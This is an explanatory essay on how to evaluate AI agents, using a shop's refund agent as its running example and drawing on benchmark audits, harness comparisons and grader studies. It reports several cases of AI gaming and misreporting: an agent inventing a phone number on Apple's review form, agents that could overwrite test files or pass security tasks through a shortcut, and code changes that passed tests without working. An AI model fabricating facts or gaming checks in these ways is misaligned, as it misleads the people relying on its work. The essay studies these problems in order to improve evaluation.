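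Brand and Burnham's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, later tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score measures how much of a rubric the work satisfied, so it doesn't mean that Epoch could have used 65% of the work. A report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still need a person to redo it.

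The refund agent's tasks are closer to GDPval's in that they are short and mostly text. But the agent will act alone, with no expert choosing between its decision and a clerk's, so the shop has to judge, as a client would, whether each decision is acceptable without further work.

### Following one long task closely

For some questions, Kapoor and colleagues would rather give up large samples. In what they call an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one long task, or a few, in a real setting. People may step in when it gets stuck on something incidental, and the evaluators study the log in detail instead of averaging scores. The team gives two reasons why benchmarks alone can mislead. A task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train a model on, which can make agents look better than they are. But an agent may also fail a task only because a website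 showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Long tasks are also too expensive to run by the hundred. When Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run, the model usage alone cost about $20,000.

In the first trial of their project CRUX, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the other steps, such as signing the app, posting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own Mac virtual machine and accounts. Setup took the team about eight hours. Two dry runs, which left out Apple's submission and review process, exposed bugs in the scaffold. The team told the agent that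 this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

The agent built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and submission. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The team had to step in once when it should not have been necessary, because the agent could not find login details it had already received.

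The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking the team for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, so an evaluator who recorded only whether the app reached the store would have missed this. An agent that makes up a missing fact on an official form would be a serious worry for the shop, even if the form was accepted.

The trial is good evidence that an agent could publish an app in 2026 with very little help, but it provides almost no information about how often one would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. One success was still enough reason to warn Apple four weeks before publishing, since a spammer who submits thousands of apps doesn't need them all to get through. The shop needs a success rate, so it can't replace its 200 requests with a trial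 like this. But it could have a clerk watch every step as the agent works through a few complicated cases, such as a customer with three orders and one lost parcel.

### When the task is at fault

Tasks taken from real work can still be unfair. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of problems that users of 12 open-source Python projects reported and programmers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see, some of which came with the original fix. OpenAI noticed that some problems were unfair, and in 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

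OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes a second review of that set, covering the 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults.

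In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix failed if it gave the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

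OpenAI audited only problems that gave a model trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 82 of the 500. If those were impossible to solve, no system could score more than about 84%, and the best published result had already reached 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass. In one, it had to add an option that the description did not clearly require, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. The projects are public and many AI developers train models on them, so the three models had probably learned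 the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

In July it withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

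- AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and examined failed attempts, going over each task several times. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before they looked at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

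Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so neither could find a broken task that the filter had missed.

The audit sorts most of the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests require a particular way of solving the problem that the instructions don't mention. Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that the model could not reasonably work out. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults tend to reduce scores, because a model can do good work and still fail. The fourth kind, low-coverage tests, raises scores, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

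If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. It may have passed a weak test, guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer in training. So the model's real ability is not necessarily higher than its score.

OpenAI has an interest in reporting these faults, since most of them make its own models look worse than they are. But it also published evidence that its models had seen test answers, which makes them look better. It proposes that experts write new tasks privately, and gives GDPval as an example. However, OpenAI has since published the requests and reference files for 220 GDPval tasks, which limits that protection. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and score agents only on those.

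### Passing without doing the work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a pass to be meaningful. The first is task validity, which means that an agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader should report success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second.

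In 38% of the tasks in the airline half of τ-bench, the customer asks for something the agent has to refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader compares the airline's final database with the expected one, which should be unchanged after a correct refusal. An agent that returned only empty replies also left the database unchanged, so it passed all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In the retail half, an agent could pass only 6% of the tasks by doing nothing.

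Flaws in other benchmarks could make scores too high or too low. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the files containing the tests and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, the browser tasks relied on live websites that later changed. The changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and made a leading agent's score on the full set of 46 too low by 28 points.

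Zhu and colleagues turned what they learned into a checklist. Ten of its items concern the task:

1. State which versions of the tools the agent should use.
2. Make sure that any outside services are available and will accept enough requests.
3. Detect interruptions to those services and stop the test when they happen.
4. Clear out everything left over from the previous task.
5. Keep the agent away from the answers.
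6. Freeze the environment so that other people can reproduce it.
7. Check that the answers are correct.
8. Check that the task is set up correctly.
9. Provide a program that solves the task automatically, to show that it can be done.
10. Investigate odd results in trial runs.

The tenth item can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. If agents keep failing a task that seems easy, the task may be impossible. If they succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut. While applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one kind of attack. The agents could pass by contacting the target server directly, without attacking the website.

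The second part of the checklist covers the grader, which should accept every correct end state, detect unwanted changes elsewhere, and not reward an agent for guessing or listing every possible answer. The third part covers how evaluators report results, including known weaknesses, statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines. None of the ten benchmarks met every item in the third part.

The shop can try two simple programs on its test before running the agent. The first takes the correct action on every request and should pass all 200. If it fails any, the grader or the answer key is wrong. The second does nothing and should pass none, since a customer who never hears back has not had her request settled.

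This table shows how common faults could appear in the refund test. The examples are invented.

| Fault | Effect on the score | In the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Too low | The grader accepts "faulty" as the reason for a refund but not "defective" |
| Underspecified task | Too low | The grader expects a return label that the policy never mentions |
| Misleading task | Too low | The agent's copy of the policy has last year's return window |
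| Broken environment | Too low | The imitation order database goes offline partway through |
| Low-coverage test | Too high | The grader checks that the agent paid the customer but not how much |
| Pass for doing nothing | Too high | Silence counts as a correct refusal |
| Answers within reach | Too high | The clerk's old decision is still in the order file |
| Answers seen before the test | Too high | The vendor tuned the agent on the same requests |

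Tests that cover too little are easy to overlook because people tend to investigate failures before passes. Even good tests may miss things that matter to the people who receive the work. Kapoor and colleagues mention that project maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench solutions that pass.

### A floor and a human baseline

Once the tasks are sound, the shop can work out what an agent with no skill would score. Under the policy, staff should refuse 60 of the 200 requests. An agent that refuses every refund gets those 60 right and the rest wrong, so the floor is 30%. An agent that scored 35% would have done barely better than that.

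An agent that pays every customer in full would score much higher, perhaps not far below 70%, since the policy allows a refund in most of the other cases. But it would also pay 60 people whose requests the shop should refuse, and the shop's claim rules out even one payment outside the policy. The agent that refuses everything is useless, but it never breaks that limit, so it is the fairer floor for an agent that must also respect it. A floor like this isn't a fault in the test, because real customers do make requests that the shop should refuse, and removing those requests would make the sample less like the work.

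For the human baseline, trained clerks decide the same 200 requests with the same policy and files, without seeing the original decisions. They get 192 of the 200 right (96%). The clerks can't be the people who wrote the answer key, because they would mostly be agreeing with themselves. If several clerks give the same answer to a request and it differs from the key, somebody should check whether the key is wrong.

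The floor and the human baseline together make a middling score easier to interpret. One way to combine them is to measure how far an agent has come from one to the other:

(agent's score − floor) ÷ (staff's score − floor)

An agent that gets 63% right is halfway between the 30% floor and the staff's 96%, since (63 − 30) ÷ (96 − 30) = 0.5. Without the floor, 63% might look like about two-thirds of what staff can do.

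Which humans to compare the system with depends on the decision. GDPval's professionals had long experience and a record of promotion, so a model that loses to them may still match a typical worker. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index chose which of their past projects to sell, and presumably left out their weakest work. Those baselines suit a study of how AI compares with good professional work. The shop is deciding whether the agent can take over from its clerks, so it should compare the agent with ordinary trained clerks rather than the most experienced person in the department.

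The staff's score of 96% shows that the 95% threshold is realistic, but it doesn't change the threshold, which the shop based on the harm that mistakes would do. If the clerks had scored 85%, the shop would have been asking the agent to do far better than the people it already trusts. The shop might have had good reasons for that, but it would also have had to consider whether its policy was too unclear for even trained staff to agree on how to apply it.

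The clerks should work at their normal pace. If they know the result may decide whether an agent takes over their work, they may check every file twice, and the baseline will be better than the service customers usually get. Mixing the old requests into the clerks' usual queue would reduce this problem, as long as the payments go to the imitation shop and not to last quarter's customers.

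## Giving the system a fair run

The clerks decide the 200 requests with the whole policy in front of them and as much time as they usually have. The agent also needs suitable conditions, which someone has to choose. Its score depends on the scaffold, settings and budget as well as the model, and any of these three can make a capable model look poor. If the scaffold drops a customer's first message once the conversation gets long, the agent will ask again for an order number it has already received, and a stronger model may not fix this.

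An evaluator can test a system under the conditions users will have, or look for the conditions under which it does best, which is called elicitation. The shop mainly needs the first kind of test, because it is deciding whether to let this agent settle its customers' requests. But if the agent falls short, elicitation would help the shop decide whether to change the settings or look for another agent. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows for both aims. It advises evaluators to grade every model's output the same way, but lets them adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to find out what it can do.

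### Prompt and tools

The refund agent's prompt contains the shop's policy and some instructions for writing to customers. The shop should test the agent with that prompt, because every customer will deal with an agent running on it. The argument for improving the prompt first is that wording that suits one model can confuse another, so a low score shows little about what the second model could do with better instructions. If the shop were comparing two vendors' agents, it should let each vendor write its own prompt. With a shared prompt, which would look fairer, one agent might win only because the prompt happened to suit it.

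The agent should also have the same tools in the test as at work. An extra tool can make the score too high, and a missing one can make it too low. Suppose the agent gets partial refunds wrong because it has no calculator. Testing it with a calculator would show whether that fixes the problem, but the shop could rely on the better score only if it also gave the agent a calculator at work.

### Reasoning effort

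Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers. More effort costs more and makes the customer wait longer, so the shop chooses a setting for users that it is willing to pay for on every request.

A model usually performs best at its highest effort setting, but not always. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models at three effort levels on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits a whole group. Eleven passed more often at their highest level than at their lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 48.9%, while Muse Wonder Full's rose by only 0.4 percentage points and Gemini 4 Carbon's fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. An evaluator looking for a model's best performance therefore has to try several levels.

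Sometimes a published score comes from a setting that customers can't buy. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the ExploitBench benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher score came from a reasoning level the company doesn't offer commercially. The higher score may be useful to somebody studying what the model could do, but not to a buyer.

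### Time and token limits

Evaluators usually stop a run after a certain time, number of steps or number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Limits keep tests affordable, and for a long time they made little difference because agents got stuck early. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that this had changed for computer security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the company Irregular ran with much larger budgets than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain took more tokens than the last.

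*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other fields by testing six models on five benchmarks with raised token limits. It also used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary so that the model can keep going. The table shows how much the average score rose between the limit that evaluators typically use and the higher one.

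| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

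The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there varied a lot. The typical limit on SWE-Bench Pro was already generous, so the small gain there doesn't mean that budget is unimportant in programming. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, all six models stopped improving within the small typical limit. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

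A tight token limit also distorts scores by cutting off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the length of security tasks, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a leading model could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a low limit can hide progress between generations.

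McFadyen and colleagues were generous in another way that the shop shouldn't copy. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right after the model submitted it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra attempts added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. When the researchers rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The refund agent will get only one attempt, because it can't start again after paying the wrong sum.

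To choose a limit, AISI recommends looking at a measure proposed by Irregular:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

This figure is high when the limit is so low that hardly any run succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then goes up again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The limit at which the figure is lowest is a sensible budget if a failed attempt only wastes tokens. It's less suitable for the shop, because paying a fraudster loses far more money than the tokens cost.

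Refund requests are short, and the agent has no way to check whether a vase broke in the post, so a much higher processing limit probably wouldn't help much. The shop can check by running the same practice requests at its planned limit and at ten times that limit. If the same requests fail both times, the limit is probably not the cause.

### The provider and the safeguards

Several companies may sell access to the same model, and it may perform better through some than others. A provider might set a lower limit on input length, or use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing. A bug in the software that runs the model can also make its answers worse without producing an error message. The Network advises evaluators to record which provider they used and compare a few early results with the developer's published scores. A large gap is a reason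 to investigate before running the whole test.

To measure the most a model can do, the evaluator should look for a provider that runs it at full quality. The shop should test with the provider that will serve its customers, even if another is better, and ask the vendor to report any change. Keeping to one provider isn't always possible. Koc and colleagues left out one combination of model and scaffold because the scaffold's standard version couldn't send its requests only to the intended provider.

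Evaluators must also choose between testing realistic use, with safeguards on, and testing full ability, with safeguards off. Safeguards are filters and other measures that stop a system from giving dangerous help. At a household goods shop, they might be triggered by a customer who writes that the handle came off a kitchen knife and "nearly killed" her. The shop should test its agent with the safeguards on, because customers will use the agent with them on. If they make the agent refuse to answer, the request counts as a failure, even though the agent may have understood the policy. Somebody assessing whether a model could help an attacker has better reason to switch them off, since an attacker may find a way around them. The Network asks evaluators to state which they did and why.

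### Tuning on separate requests

Finding good settings takes trial and error, and AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" because methods that work for one model or task often don't carry over to another. The Network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets before starting:

1. **An exploratory set** of perhaps two to five items. The evaluator tries things out on these by hand and reads what the system produces.
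2. **A tuning set**, usually 70–80% of the items, on which the evaluator compares prompts and settings.
3. **An evaluation set**, usually the remaining 20–30%. The evaluator doesn't look at these items until tuning is over, and reports only the result on them.

The evaluator also records every change, including the ones that didn't help, along with the reason for it and its effect. Other people can then judge whether the final set-up gave the system a fair chance.

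If the shop divided its 200 requests this way, only 40 to 60 would be left for the final test, and each would count for about two percentage points of the result. It would do better to keep all 200 for the final test and use other old requests for exploring and tuning. This fits the Network's advice that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that having enough items in each set matters more.

Tuning a system on the same items used to score it inflates the score, partly through luck. Suppose each of ten prompts would get 90% of all the shop's requests right. On any 200 requests, some will do a little better and others a little worse. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 93% on average, even though all ten are equally good. The effect is smaller when the prompts succeed and fail on the same requests, but reporting the top score still favours whichever prompt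 was lucky. Scoring the chosen prompt on a fresh set of requests removes that advantage.

The other cause is that people fix the cases they can see, which is also why the vendor shouldn't see the 200 requests before the test. The Decoder reported an extreme example from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with Duke University. The model scored 97.1% on a puzzle game with a scaffold that people had built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

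Some repairs during the final run are legitimate. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, separated "spurious" obstacles from "real" ones. Evaluators could repair a spurious obstacle during the final test, for instance by fixing its cause and rerunning the task. They could work on real weaknesses only with the practice tasks, and any that remained counted against the agent. For the shop, a crash in the imitation order database is a spurious obstacle, while misreading the return window is a real one. The shop should agree on such distinctions before the test, because a manager who has promised a launch date will be tempted to label real weaknesses as spurious.

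### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can depend on the scaffold, the software around the model, which ARC Prize calls a "harness". It is a set of turn-based puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score measures how efficiently they use their actions relative to a human baseline.

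In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its earlier moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, as it does in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

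OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that any customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He also concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue".

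When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways on games that it doesn't publish. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs below, with the costs rounded here to the nearest hundred dollars:

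| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

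The two famous figures are the best scores in their respective columns and come from different effort levels. When both are set to high effort, the gap is even wider, at 54.8% against 99.9%. The model scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize reports one run per setting, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance, but chance does not plausibly explain the gap between the two harnesses.

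The 62.7% figure shows how Astra compares with other models when all of them get the same minimal interface. ARC Prize thinks this is a reasonable demand because a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should cope with such an interface. The 99.9% figure shows how well Astra plays when it uses the memory features its developer built for it. A company that plans to use those features should care more about the 99.9%.

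Much of the criticism concerned how people used the numbers. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, still a very large improvement. TNW also objects that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. That seems a little harsh, since TNW says the adapter uses documented features available to any developer. A buyer would have to switch them on, though, and one who didn't could get a much weaker system.

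TNW also reports a broader complaint from two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, after OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post. They call rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that configurations often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed when they revise a score. For ARC-AGI-3, at least, the whole table is public.

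In OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score, with labels.

### How much the scaffold usually matters

ShellBench suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold, while ARC-AGI-3 might suggest the opposite. Besides varying reasoning effort, Koc and colleagues ran their twelve models in five ready-made scaffolds, which they also call harnesses. Each task gives the agent a workspace with files, emails and sometimes outdated or misleading records. They made three attempts at each combination, for a total of 53,100 runs in November 2026.

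Across the eleven models that ran in all five scaffolds, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in average pass rates and the scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 4% came from particular pairings that did unusually well or badly, and from chance. The scaffolds' average pass rates ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%.

Those shares depend heavily on which models are compared. The weakest model passed 18.8% of the time and the strongest 62.5%, so the model's share of the variation was bound to be large. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the scaffold for 16.5%. A team that has already narrowed its choice to good models therefore has more reason to worry about the scaffold than the overall figure suggests.

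Averages also hide bad pairings of model and scaffold. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in a scaffold called Hermes but 53.2% in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the scaffold Pi and lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. An evaluator who tried only one scaffold could have judged either model better, depending on the scaffold. The experiment can't show what caused these differences, because changing the scaffold changes several things at once, including the prompt, the tools and the software that runs them.

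The lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, which came first of the five scaffolds. But OpenClaw averaged 45.23% and Pi averaged 45.22%, which is a tie. The order also changed when the researchers left out the requirements about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, with Codex moving from fourth place to first.

The results of ShellBench and ARC-AGI-3 are compatible. The five scaffolds in ShellBench are finished products that people use for everyday work, while ARC Prize deliberately made its Standard harness minimal. Replacing one good scaffold with another probably affects results less than restoring a model's memory in the middle of a long game. The refund agent's vendor may have written its own scaffold, which could be as good as those products or as bare as ARC Prize's, so the shop should test the exact combination of model and scaffold it will use.

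Cost may settle the choice when pass rates are close. Averaged over ten models, a ShellBench run cost an estimated $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw. Within OpenClaw, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 63.0% of attempts at $0.33 each, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.4% at $1.94.

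## Grading the output

The refund agent has worked through all 200 requests, and the shop has a payment record, a case file and a reply to the customer for each one. The shop now has to find out which requests pass. It can use a program, a language model or senior staff to grade them. All of these graders make mistakes, and a bad grader can change a score more than switching to a better model would.

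### Programs, model judges and experts

| Grader | What it works from | Cost | Common mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The details its author thought to check, such as the sum and the card | Almost nothing per output, once somebody has written and tested it | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form, and passes faults that nobody wrote a check for |
| Model judge | The text, files and logs that the evaluator supplies | Usually cents, sometimes many dollars | Overlooks broken rules, and misjudges work it can't inspect properly |
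| Expert | The finished work, and knowledge of what it is for | Minutes or hours of skilled time | Misses faults that show only when somebody runs or measures the work, and disagrees with other experts |

Programs can be bad at recognising right answers. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) had a data-analysis agent called LAMBDA answer 153 questions that each had one correct number. A person read the full transcripts and found 72 right answers. A simple program that took the last number in the output as the answer accepted only 19 of them, which would have given LAMBDA a score of 12% instead of 47%. LAMBDA often ended its output with suggestions for further analysis, and these often contained numbers too.

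A better program, which first looked for the passage most relevant to the question, accepted 62 of the 72 right answers. Having a language model recheck the answers this program rejected raised the total to 70. None of these methods accepted any of the 81 wrong answers. But the results of 62 and 70 both depended on follow-up messages asking the agent to reply with a single number. Without those messages, the program and the model together recognised only 25 right answers. One person labelled the answers and could see the automatic grades at first, though with a single correct number there was little room for opinion. For the refund agent, it is therefore better to read the amount from the payment record than to search for it in the reply.

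A program is often the better choice for a clear rule, even if a model judge has the same information. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model judge the full record of each run, including every action the agent took, and the code of the programs that would check it. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a combination of programs and model judges had found. It also missed 15 of 118 cases in which an agent had trouble recovering from a technical error. It sometimes explained away what the agent had done.

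Adding the server logs didn't help the judge, which missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The programs caught them by comparing the agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones. They can't catch a violation that isn't on the list, so the true number of violations may be higher than 27. The shop should still use a program for its card rule, which needs no interpretation.

Experts can notice problems that nobody anticipated, but they can also approve work that doesn't do what it claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the effect of 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster or more efficient. Human maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, had accepted all 30. Nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse on the main workload. Many came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old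 code, so they were no evidence that the change had worked. Similarly, a senior clerk who reads the reply "I have refunded the full price" can't tell from it whether any money moved.

### Maintainers reject much of what passes the tests

Programming is a good field for comparing graders, because projects have both automatic tests and people who review every change. METR first made this comparison in a small 2025 study, described in its *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and found that none could be merged (added to the project) without further work.

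Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, compared with the 1.3 hours the tasks had taken the original programmers. So the agent had done useful work, but passing the tests didn't mean the work was finished. Both projects were large and had unusually strict standards, and a less formal project might have accepted more.

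In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written them as attempts at 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI had stopped using because of faulty tests and leaked answers.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written the code. They accepted each change or asked for improvements, and gave their main reason. The projects' usual automatic checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

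METR mixed the models' changes with 47 that people had written and the projects had already accepted. This time, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Human review is evidently noisy, so comparing the models with a perfect score would have been unfair. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

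After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than those from the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups:

- **Code quality.** The change was long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
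- **Damage elsewhere.** The change solved the reported problem but broke other parts of the project.
- **Core functionality.** The change didn't properly solve the problem at all, despite passing the tests.

These faults aren't equally serious, and the mix varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. A company that cares only whether its software works could overlook many of the style problems, but the gap isn't only a matter of taste.

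Each model had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments from a reviewer and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR also thinks better prompts could have fixed many of the problems. The study covers three projects and one scaffold, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

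The study also gives weak evidence that the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

Hiding the author from the reviewers was probably important. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For documentation updates, 85.4% were willing if a person had written the change and 66.9% if an AI had. For added tests, the figures were 79.5% and 61.5%. People don't always do what they say in a survey, but a bias of that size could have accounted for much of METR's result if the maintainers had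 known which changes came from a model.

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with the newest models, but two benchmarks from 2026 suggest the same conclusion. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. Judged by tests alone, every model would have passed 60–80% of these tasks, but rubrics for qualities such as maintainability exposed a lot of unfinished work. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers of 36 projects to write tasks and define what they would accept. In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Newer models have come out since. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. The designers wanted difficult tasks, so the scores don't show how often models would satisfy maintainers in ordinary work.

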